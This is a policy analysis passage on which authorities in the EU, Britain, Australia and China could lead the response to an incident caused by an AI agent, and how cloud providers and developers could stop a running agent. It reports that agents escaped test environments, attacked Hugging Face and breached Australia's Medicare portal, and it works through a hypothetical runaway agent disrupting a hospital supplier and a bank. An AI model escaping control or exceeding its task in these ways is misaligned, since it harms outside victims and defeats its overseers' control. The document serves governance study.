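The AI Act creates some contact between AI and cybersecurity officials. Its board of member states should cooperate "as appropriate" with EU bodies in many fields, including cybersecurity. ENISA has a permanent seat on the Act's advisory forum, which must meet at least twice a year. National AI authorities must have staff who understand cybersecurity. These arrangements could help officials get to know one another before an incident, but none of them determines who would lead the response.

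The Commission is a stronger link between the two structures. The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, and every reference to the Office in the AI Act means the Commission. The Commission is also a full participant in EU-CyCLONe when a large-scale incident could seriously affect the services that NIS2 covers, and an observer at other times. It could therefore pass information between the two structures if the right officials were talking to each other.

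In May 2026, the Commission had not yet worked out this division internally. OpenAI had offered it access to a model designed for cybersecurity work, but a spokesman said the Commission had not decided who would get it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department, including its cybersecurity directorate, as possible recipients. Officials had time to consider this offer, but the same uncertainty during an incident could take up the first day of the response.

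The AI Office and a response team might also have conflicting aims. The AI Office can order a company to keep data about a system under its supervision to preserve evidence, while a response team might want the company to wipe an infected server as quickly as possible. Copying the data first would often satisfy both, but someone has to notice the conflict before the server is wiped.

### How the Commission has used its powers since August

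The AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers and covered the security of their models, independent testing, and how they monitor models already on the market. The second concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the Commission's own count as more than 30 companies for both subjects combined.

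The Commission did not publish the list of recipients. By mid-September it was linking the safety requests to incidents in which agents had got out of their test environments. A spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission also said it was building its own secure test environments so it could examine models without relying entirely on what companies told it.

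In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, convened the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Soon afterwards, at a summit in Dublin, she confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the Euronews report said the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, as the August letters did, so she may have been referring to those letters.

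On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first questions that were clearly about the incidents themselves. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. She said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

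The attack on Hugging Face has therefore led to official requests for information, but apparently nothing stronger. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the October step as an investigation. Other reports mention only information requests, which can come before an investigation, and in November Virkkunen was still speaking of investigations as a possible next step. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that there was no finding of a breach and no penalty, and that the legal form of the requests was not public. The form matters because the Commission can send a simple request or issue a formal decision, and under the omnibus rules for AI systems a company does not have to answer a simple request.

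The Commission's right to act over the Hugging Face attack is in dispute. Some legal experts think the AI Act does not cover the attack because it began during a test, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the rules do not apply inside the test environment but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

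That reading makes practical sense, since an agent does the same harm whether or not it was supposed to be in a test. However, the text gives it only limited support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an escape. The Commission would have a better argument if one of the models was already on sale, because the exemption covers only what happens before a product reaches the market. A court may eventually have to decide. Until then, a developer could challenge the AI Office's authority in the kind of incident that caused most concern in 2026, leaving only the cyber bodies with an undisputed role.

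### When the harm comes from several agents

Even where the Act does apply, critics argue that its incident rules are designed for cases with a single culprit. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) found that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems, assumes that one system fails once and causes one identifiable harm. But AI agents increasingly deal with other agents, and their interactions can cause harm even if each agent works as its developer intended.

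One of their examples is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms began responding to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. Another is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They also point to a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless, so no single task would clearly have been a reportable incident under the draft.

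This matters for reporting. Suppose, in a version of the test case, that the German supplier uses a purchasing agent from one company and a hospital uses an ordering agent from another. The hospital's agent cancels an order when the delivery date slips, and the supplier's agent responds by buying fewer parts, which delays the next delivery further. After a week the hospital is short of equipment. Each provider can check its own logs and find nothing wrong. If each concludes that the other's agent was the cause, perhaps neither will send a report.

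The problem gets worse after an incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a discussion among 36 experts, notes that model developers know how a model behaves while the companies using it see its effects, and that confidentiality clauses often stop them from comparing their data. Each can then plausibly say that the harm began elsewhere. In most countries a victim must prove that a particular company was careless, which may be impossible if no company was. The Commission proposed a liability law that would have made such claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

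The text of the Act partly addresses this. It defines a serious incident as one that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so the system need not be the only cause. A provider must report once it establishes that a causal link is reasonably likely, without waiting for proof. The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. Where relevant, providers of high-risk systems must study such interactions after their systems go on sale. Guidance can explain these provisions but cannot remove them. In the example, both providers would have good reason to look beyond their own logs, and if both found a likely link, both would have to report.

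The Act also lets people and organisations complain to the authorities, and the omnibus allows the AI Office to act on such a complaint before it opens an investigation. The scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a wider danger from general-purpose models. However, the draft guidance lacked the structured channel for third parties and whistleblowers that the critics wanted.

The Act does not make anybody responsible for connecting the reports. National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about any serious incident reported to them, and reports about systems the AI Office supervises already go to the Commission. It would therefore receive both accounts of the hospital shortage and could connect them, but it would receive nothing if neither provider recognised an incident. Virkkunen admitted in November that she had no overall picture, which suggests that the Commission has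 trouble connecting reports even when they all concern one company's agents.

The guidance could help by telling providers to report suspected interactions even if they cannot say whose system was at fault. The European Commission's notice on the draft, *AI Act* (2025), asked for examples of overlap with other reporting rules, which suggests that officials knew an incident could fall under several regimes. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, officials have until late 2027 to settle the matter before most of these reports fall due.

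### Germany and Ireland in the test case

In the original test case, an American developer's agent runs partly on servers in Ireland and disrupts a German hospital supplier. The developer built both the model and the agent, and its legal representative in the EU is assumed to be in Dublin. Several authorities could claim jurisdiction over the incident.

| Body | Its part in the incident | What decides its rank |
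|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Supervises the developer | The AI Act puts it ahead of national AI authorities on this developer |
| Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's choice as its main AI Act authority | Could ask the AI Office to act | Must leave supervision of the developer to the AI Office |
| Ireland's AI Act authorities | The developer's representative is in Ireland | Support the AI Office, which sends them copies of its requests about the agent |
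| BSI, Germany's cyber agency | Receives the supplier's report and helps it recover | Responsible in Germany; no rule ranks it against the AI Office |
| Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre | Could help trace activity on servers in Ireland | An equal of the BSI, with which it should cooperate |
| EU-CyCLONe and ENISA | Share information if the crisis grows | Support governments but cannot command them |
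| German and Irish police | Could investigate a possible crime | National criminal law; no EU rule puts them above or below the others |

The BSI would start the response, because it gets the supplier's early warning within a day. The AI Office may not hear until day 7, because the developer takes two days to discover its agent's role and the code of practice then gives it five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Even then, the developer will report only if it accepts that this is a serious incident. If the BSI traced the agent to an address in Ireland, it could contact its Irish counterpart through the network of response teams. It could also call the AI Office, but only if it suspected that an AI developer was involved, and no specific rule appears to require the call.

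EU-CyCLONe would probably have only a minor role. Ireland hosts some of the servers but suffers no damage, and Australia is not a member state, so Germany is the only EU country seriously affected. The incident would count as large-scale only if it overwhelmed Germany's capacity to respond. A test based on the damage in each member state can miss an incident whose damage is spread across the world.

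Once the AI Office knew, it could demand information from the developer about its model. If a rule for AI systems applied, it could also use its powers over systems, which include ordering the developer to keep records and inspecting its premises in the EU, with help from the Irish authorities if the developer had an office in Dublin. It could not inspect premises in California, where the engineers who understand the agent are. The AI Office can fine a company that refuses to comply, but a fine takes time, and the agent would still be running.

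In practice, the BSI would probably lead on helping the German victim, and the AI Office would lead on dealing with the developer. This could work well if they shared information, since each would be doing the job it understands. But neither could set the other's priorities, and the AI Office's procedures are better suited to checking compliance than to handling an emergency.

If the agent had only cancelled orders through a valid account, the BSI might have no clear reason to step in. The AI Office would then be the obvious lead, because no other EU body has authority over the developer. It would still need the developer to report the incident, or the supplier to realise that an AI agent had cancelled its orders and complain to the Office.

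## Who would lead in the United Kingdom, Australia, China and other countries?

A country without an AI Office or a Super Intelligence Force would probably handle an AI incident through its general emergency plans. These usually name a lead department for each kind of emergency, such as a flood, an epidemic or a power cut. Britain and Australia publish their lists, which show which departments would probably lead the response to an AI incident.

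### How Britain chooses a lead department

In the United Kingdom, one government department leads on each type of emergency. *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, a UK Government document, lists these departments as of August 2023. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, picks the lead. It normally chooses the department already responsible for that policy area, so the Treasury leads if financial services fail. The lead can change during an emergency. For a flood in England, for example, the environment department runs the response and the housing department runs the recovery.

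The lead department identifies the other departments that need to take part, makes sure each has a clear role, and coordinates them. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland lead on the matters devolved to them, including most of health. *The Amber Book*, the UK Government's crisis manual, refers officials to the same list.

AI is not named in any of the 44 entries, which run from infectious disease to the disruption of emergency services. The government keeps a few types of risk off the published list for national security reasons.

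An AI incident could still fit the list, because the entries for critical sectors depend on what has failed, not why, and cover cyber attacks, major software failures and supply chain problems. If an AI agent stopped payments across the country, the Treasury would lead whether a criminal had directed the agent or nobody had. The American plan is less suited to such an incident, because it gives a leading role to the FBI, whose director wants to concentrate on people with criminal intent.

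The British rule is less helpful when an agent damages several sectors at once. The Treasury would have a claim to lead because of the banks, the transport department because of the railways and the science department because of the phone networks. If it is unclear who should have the overall lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and coordinates the response until one is chosen. Directive 41 has no such interim arrangement. Under the British entry for severe storms, the Cabinet Office coordinates from the start if a storm is likely to affect many sectors, and each department looks after its own sector. The government could write a similar entry for AI incidents without passing a law.

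Even then, somebody would have to deal with the developer, and a department that leads because its own sector has been hit may not know the company or the technology. The science department was responsible for AI policy when the list came out, but the AI Security Institute, which has much of the technical knowledge, is now part of the Cabinet Office.

### What British bodies can order

The AI Security Institute can explain what an agent did, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it has no statutory mandate, and it cannot give a developer orders. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victims and issues warnings, but it is not a regulator either.

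Sector regulators have legal powers, mostly over the firms they supervise. In 2026 British financial authorities issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience. It created no statutory duty, but Schwab and colleagues class this kind of guidance as enforceable because a firm that ignores it is likely to be questioned by its supervisor. Such guidance is a quick way to influence how a bank prepares for AI incidents, but it doesn't cover a developer whose agent has got into the bank's systems from outside.

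The Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, can act against some foreign companies. British data protection law can apply to those that offer services to people in the UK, and the Commissioner can demand information from them and order them to stop unlawful processing. However, the incident must involve personal data, and an AI agent can halt a payment system without accessing any.

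In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator. Under British practice, that regulator could also lead the response to an AI emergency. The Food Standards Agency regulates food and also leads when food is contaminated in most of the UK, and the Health and Safety Executive has a similar dual role in serious industrial accidents. An AI regulator with both roles could demand a developer's logs and coordinate the departments dealing with the damage. Parliament would have to give it the legal powers, and the Cabinet Office would have to name it as the lead.

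### Who had a claim on the agent in Australia's Medicare portal?

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework works in much the same way. For each hazard, it names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official. Cyber incidents go to the Department of Home Affairs, where the National Cyber Security Coordinator normally takes charge. The definition of a cyber incident covers "unwanted or unexpected" events that could affect a computer system or its information, even if there is no attacker. An AI agent breaking into a government portal fits this definition well.

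AI has no entry of its own. If a hazard is new and no existing plan can deal with it, the National Emergency Management Agency, which also leads on bushfires and floods, takes charge by default until the government agrees on a more suitable agency.

On paper, then, Australia always has a lead. In September, however, the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the Medicare breach four days after the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) did. Services Australia had rated the impact as low, and the framework is meant for events that need a response across government, so it may never have been used. A small breach can matter a great deal if the same agents are visiting other countries' systems, but a plan whose use depends on the damage within Australia does not account for that.

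At least four Australian bodies had an interest in the agent. None had an easy way to make OpenAI answer questions.

| Body | Its interest in the breach | What it could demand from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| ASD | A break-in at a government system | Apparently nothing; it asked for a call |
| Federal police | A possible computer crime | Evidence, normally with American help and only in a criminal case |
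| Information Commissioner | Possible misuse of personal information | Probably documents and answers, if personal information was involved |
| AI Safety Institute | Why the agent left its task | Nothing; it relies on cooperation |

Australian police would first need to suspect a crime. Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* notes that criminal liability commonly depends on intent, so proving it is a problem outside American law too. Even with a suspect, Australian officers cannot search an office in San Francisco. They would normally ask the US government to obtain the evidence, which can take months. Under an agreement in force since 2024, police in either country can also send orders directly to certain communications companies in the other. The agreement was designed for data that these companies hold for their users, so it may not cover a developer's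 records of its own agent.

The privacy regulator had the opposite difficulty. It had the best legal reach, because Australian privacy law can apply to foreign companies that do business in the country, which lets the Commissioner pursue a developer such as OpenAI directly. But according to Live Science, the portal held aggregate statistics and was separate from the systems with individual claims and payments. The Commissioner therefore had little ground to act unless the non-public files turned out to contain personal information.

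Australia's rules on AI offered no better route, because most of them concern AI that governments buy and use. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Australian provisions on testing AI, 13 of them from New South Wales. State agencies there must ask whether a system resists being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These are good questions to ask before adopting an agent, but Services Australia had not adopted OpenAI's agent and did not know it was there.

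The taskforce that the federal government set up after the breach can bring the four bodies together, so the AI Safety Institute should not have to rely on someone else to involve it. But the taskforce does not by itself give any of them new powers over an American company. A claim for damages might be more promising. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that she did not think a company could avoid responsibility by saying that the AI had acted on its own. But compensation would come long after the emergency, and the Medicare breach caused little measurable damage to claim for.

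### AI in China's emergency planning

China has added AI to its general emergency plan. The version released in February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that the country needed systems for monitoring AI, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies.

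Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. The authorities first try to prevent it and prepare for it, then watch for warning signs, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a guide that applies these phases to generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advises companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically.

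The guide covers how companies should prepare, and an entry in the national plan does not by itself settle which agency would lead. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a strong candidate. Its rules require providers of AI services that could influence public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before launch. Chinese officials therefore know who many of the country's developers are before anything goes wrong and can block a service from launching, whereas Australia has no comparable power over OpenAI.

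Zhang and colleagues think preparation is the weak part of the system. Most Chinese rules deal with harmful content and ordinary security failures, while the emergency plan lists AI alongside natural disasters. They want regulators to require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if a model reaches a set threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

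Such policies could make a disaster less likely, but somebody still has to take charge if one happens. They also target extreme events, such as an AI helping to build a weapon of mass destruction or escaping human control and copying itself. The authors expect an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The test case and all the 2026 incidents described earlier are far smaller than that.

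China's power over developers also stops at its border. If an American company's agent damaged a Chinese hospital during an internal test, the company might never have registered anything in China. Beijing would then have no obvious way to apply its detailed AI rules to that company.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The study that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026 shows how many governments are in Australia's position. It covers nineteen individual jurisdictions and the European Union, none of them home to a developer of the most advanced models by the authors' definition. Between 8 June and 30 July, the researchers read the original texts of laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills. They looked for four things:

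- duties to assess risks to whole sectors or to society
- ways of testing models or checking claims about them
- prohibitions, and any means of detecting a breach
- duties to report serious incidents

The team left one of these headings blank only when a complete search found nothing, and it then asked an outside expert to check its findings for that jurisdiction. The study leaves out defence and national security, where many of the rules are secret.

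The researchers found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Reporting had the fewest provisions of the four areas, with 27. Eight jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had no such duty of their own and relied on EU law. Outside the EU, no binding duty on developers was in force yet.

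The eight governments could still hear about an incident. The study counts only rules aimed at general-purpose AI, and a bank in one of these places might have to report a break-in under ordinary cybersecurity or financial law. The government would then receive the victim's account, as in the test case, but not the developer's explanation.

Several other countries have added AI to existing reporting systems. India added attacks that exploit AI to the events that organisations must report to its national cyber response team within six hours. South Korea has a binding law on large models, but its reporting rule is in separate, voluntary guidance for financial companies. That guidance covers serious incidents that may be about to happen, so it would capture near-misses that most rules ignore. In Japan, the duty to report applies within government and through its contracts with suppliers. A Japanese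 expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", since ignoring it can affect their chances of winning public contracts.

All three governments are acting through companies they already have power over, such as a bank they supervise or a supplier they pay. This is quick and often effective, but it leaves out companies with no such relationship to the government, especially foreign developers with no customers in the country.

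None of the documents creates a body to bring the information together. The closest provision directs one supervisor to form an overall view of the AI models that its licensed firms develop and use, but it covers a single sector and relies on a voluntary report. New AI agencies have not filled the gap, because only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

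### How many countries have prepared for an AI emergency?

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looks at preparation more directly. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers from Beijing and Cambridge jointly led the work. They used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 to compare 24 countries, including the United States and China. Thirteen of these countries are also in the twenty-jurisdiction study.

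The team asked 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 22 areas of capacity, and gave each country one of five grades in each area. The top two grades mean a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows the areas that matter most in an incident and the minimum a country needed to reach those grades.

| Area | Minimum requirements | Countries that met them |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | An official body with the job, a risk report, and either regular publication or warnings | 16 of 24 |
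| Emergency response | A plan that covers AI, an exercise or real response, and arrangements for coordination, review or recovery | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents | An official channel, a legal duty and evidence of handling a real incident | 6 of 24 |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | A multinational exercise involving AI, and either an agreement to share information or a joint warning | 7 of 24 |
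| Cross-border enforcement | Cooperation with another country on a case, a decision about a foreign provider, and a route for disputes or market checks | Fewer than 30% |

More governments are watching for AI risks than are ready to act on them together. The 40 per cent figure for emergency response may overstate how ready countries are. A country could qualify without holding an exercise if it had dealt with a real incident, and without rules for coordinating its agencies if it had carried out a review after an incident. The figure therefore cannot be read as the share of countries that have decided who leads.

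In another respect, the method is strict. It counted general cybersecurity rules only if they mentioned AI, although Australia's cyber plan could work well for many AI incidents without mentioning AI. The researchers also recorded "no" whenever they found no public evidence, but governments do not publish all their emergency plans. Still, both studies found incident reporting weak, though they used different methods and partly different sets of countries. High-income countries did better overall in the conference's comparison, but a country's wealth would not have helped much with the Medicare breach.

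### When the country that is harmed has no hold on the developer

Schwab and colleagues point out that most of these governments must regulate models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. Anton Leicht, a critic whose work they discuss, argues that such countries should concentrate on how people deploy AI within their borders. That makes sense for an agent that a local bank has bought, because the bank's supervisor can make it limit what the agent may do.

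The argument works less well for the incidents of 2026. Nobody in Australia had deployed the agent that entered the Medicare portal. OpenAI was running it internally, so there was no local customer to inspect and no contract to cancel. The company Hugging Face was in the same position, because it had not chosen to use the agents that attacked it.

The EU imposes duties, backed by fines, on developers that sell in its market. A smaller country can try to benefit from this. Experts told Schwab and colleagues that Switzerland has few AI rules of its own partly because it relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act. But the EU's AI Office decides when to use its powers, and an incident that harmed only Swiss companies might not be its top priority.

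A government also has some informal influence over developers that want customers in its country. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer to the parliamentary hearing in Sydney. A developer with no Australian business would have had much less reason to attend.

### The Australian bank in the test case

In the test case, the bank reports its payment failure within a day to ASD and to APRA, the bank's supervisor. The event fits the framework's definition of a cyber incident, which includes disruption to essential services, so the National Cyber Security Coordinator would lead. Neither report goes to the Coordinator automatically, but a bank that cannot make payments would attract attention much faster than a statistics portal, so a four-day delay is unlikely.

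The Coordinator would bring the agencies together. Under the Australian Government framework, coordination includes holding crisis meetings, agreeing on priorities and responsibilities, and preparing advice for ministers and information for the public. ASD could help the bank find and remove the intruder, APRA could press the bank to restore payments, and the police could begin looking for a culprit. The AI Safety Institute would have little to do at first, because nobody yet knows that an AI agent is involved.

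Australia's choice of lead would be less certain if the agent had stopped payments by misusing legitimate access. The Australian list has no entry for a failure of financial services, whereas in Britain the Treasury would lead whatever the cause. The Coordinator might keep the case if "cyber incident" were read broadly. Otherwise the National Emergency Management Agency would lead until the prime minister's department had helped to find a more suitable body, most likely the Australian Treasury.

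At hour 48 the developer in California recognises the agent as its own. It has no duty to tell Australia, and the Coordinator has no power to demand the developer's logs. If the developer calls, Australian officials can ask it to switch the agent off, and the AI Safety Institute can help them judge whether its explanation is credible. If it doesn't call, officials can disconnect the bank's affected systems and restore its payments, but the agent would keep running in Ireland and Singapore.

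## Who can order a running AI system to be stopped, and can cloud providers do it?

Several companies could stop the agent in the test case, because an agent has more than one part. A model, usually running on specialised chips, chooses the next action. An ordinary program carries it out, for example by sending a request to the bank, and returns the result to the model. If someone cuts the link between the two, the agent cannot make further decisions, although a script it has already started may keep running.

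### Four places to stop an agent

Many agents rely on a model that runs on its developer's servers. The developer can refuse requests from one customer or withdraw the model altogether. Withdrawing the model quickly stops a harmful agent wherever it operates, but also stops every harmless agent that uses the model.

The operator, the company that runs the agent, can act more selectively by ending the task and cancelling the agent's passwords, access keys and payment accounts. Unless its credentials are cancelled, an agent that loses one server may log in from another. ExecutiveGov reported that participants in NIST's May workshop thought cancelling agents' credentials needed more attention.

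A cloud provider can disconnect or switch off the servers an AI agent is running on without knowing why the software is misbehaving, or even that it is an AI agent.

The target can also block the agent, as PyPI did when it removed the malicious package in one of Anthropic's cases. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, counts 14 problems caused by AI agents and argues that websites bear the burden of nearly all of them. A website can identify the agent but not the person using it, so blocking a popular agent turns away all its users. A new "Hashed User ID", a code standing for one account, lets a site block that account alone. But the site presumably needs the agent's operator to supply the code, so the code is a poor defence against an agent that has escaped its operator's control.

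| Where to stop it | Who has the means | What stops | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Developer | Every agent that depends on the service | Courts; in some cases the US Commerce Department or the European Commission |
| Operator's account | Company running the agent | That agent's tasks and access | Courts or regulators with authority over the company |
| Rented servers | Cloud provider | Everything running on them | Courts, police and some cyber authorities in the host country |
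| Network or target | Network companies, websites and victims | The agent's access to that target | Usually nobody needs to |

In the test case, the developer is also the operator, so it controls the first two. If a German retailer instead ran an agent on a model bought from an American developer, the retailer could stop its own agent and the developer could cut off the retailer's access to the model.

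### What can a cloud provider see?

A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, which machines the customer rents and where they are. It can measure how heavily the chips are used and how much data enters and leaves. It normally doesn't read the customer's data, and encryption may prevent it from doing so. Heavy use of AI chips may suggest that a customer is running a large model, but an agent comparing prices and an agent trying to break into a bank's computers can produce similar traffic.

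Cloud providers often learn of abuse from outsiders. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It had investigated after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

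How an organisation buys a service can also limit its access to evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the workshop. A company that bought its cloud service through a reseller might have to ask the reseller for logs that only the cloud provider has. Participants wanted contracts to include rights to audit suppliers and commitments to preserve evidence.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed a much larger role for cloud providers, as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce rules. At the time, policy concentrated on who was training very large models. A provider may be able to recognise a large training run from the number of chips and how long they run, but an agent that strays from its task may use no more computing power than one that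 does not.

### What the contract allows, and what a mistake costs

The main cloud contracts let the provider suspend customers. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement, for example, allows immediate suspension if a customer's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to "any third party". That includes risks to the German supplier, which has no contract with either cloud provider but could still complain to them. The term applies whoever or whatever is behind the attack, so the provider can suspend the customer before anyone has established whether it was a criminal, a careless engineer or an uninstructed agent.

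A mistaken shutdown can harm people who did nothing wrong. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the private cloud account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. More than half a million members could not get into their accounts for about a week, and backups with another provider helped UniSuper recover. A hasty suspension could do similar damage if a runaway agent shared an account with a hospital's records. A provider can reduce the danger by disconnecting only the servers involved. It should also keep copies of their disks and, if possible, their memory, because investigators will need them.

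Cloud contracts usually limit what a customer can recover for a wrongful suspension, but the risk of losing a large customer gives providers a strong reason for caution. They are under less pressure to act quickly. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts illegal material can lose its protection from liability if it knows about the material and fails to act promptly. The Act covers cloud companies, but it was written for stored content, and how the rule applies to a running agent is uncertain. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers. In the United States, a cloud provider has no general duty to stop a customer's software from harming a stranger.

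Some people object that cloud companies shouldn't judge their customers at all. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* makes a related argument against broad "know your customer" rules for AI, which would require companies to check who their customers are and what they plan to do. The paper argues that regulators would struggle to tell risky cyber work from routine work, and that some security researchers might avoid the field to escape scrutiny. Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-equipped enforcement agencies and stronger security practices.

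Cloud companies already judge customers when they enforce their own abuse rules. In January 2021 Amazon Web Services suspended the social network Parler for failing to remove posts that encouraged violence, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Deciding what speech to host is far more contentious than deciding whether a server is attacking a bank. The privacy concern is reasonable, but a provider can respond to a specific, well-supported complaint about an attack without reading its other customers' data or asking them to explain their plans.

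Cato's objection is strongest against constant supervision. A provider that had to find misbehaving agents itself would have to examine much innocent activity, and would probably still miss an agent that places unauthorised orders through a valid account.

### US rules on who may rent computing power

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers through a Customer Identification Program, as Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains. The proposal, reproduced by Justia (2024), relied partly on the president's emergency economic powers. Providers would also have had to report some cases of foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The industry asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their models, according to i2Coalition's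 *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summary, based on a March 2025 copy, listed it as not enacted, and there is no public sign that Commerce has finalized it since. The rule would have done little in the test case because the developer is American.

The department has since acted on a narrower concern: American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but some could rent the same chips in other countries' data centres. An interim rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips for a data centre that gives companies based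 in China, or in certain other places, more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which is a small amount for an AI data centre. Data centres already serving such customers above that threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue.

The rule puts responsibility on data centre operators as well as exporters. It covers anyone who possesses the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how data centres check their customers, and that an exporter must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*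 (2026) points out that operators may also have to find out about their customers' customers, which their existing contracts may not allow.

It is uncertain whether BIS had the authority to do all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that BIS lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act to change this. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the bill, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access for national security reasons. The Senate had not passed it when BIS issued its own rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS says its rules have barred companies from renting this computing power to Chinese firms since 2023, so providers that relied on its earlier advice could face claims over past business.

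Congress may soon settle part of the dispute. On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed approved adding the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act includes restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Congress still has to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

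All these measures concern who rents the chips, and the interim rule also considers where the company is based. An American developer could pass every check even while its AI agent was disrupting a bank.

### Why financial supervisors cannot switch off the agent

Banks depend so heavily on a few cloud companies that the EU and Britain have put some technology suppliers under financial oversight. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 critical suppliers under DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' technology risks, including the European arms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand information from these companies, inspect them, recommend changes, and fine those that refuse information or inspections. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to stop using a supplier that leaves serious risks unresolved.

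In Britain the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then set rules for its services to financial firms, investigate it and give it binding directions. They can also restrict its business with financial firms if it breaks the rules.

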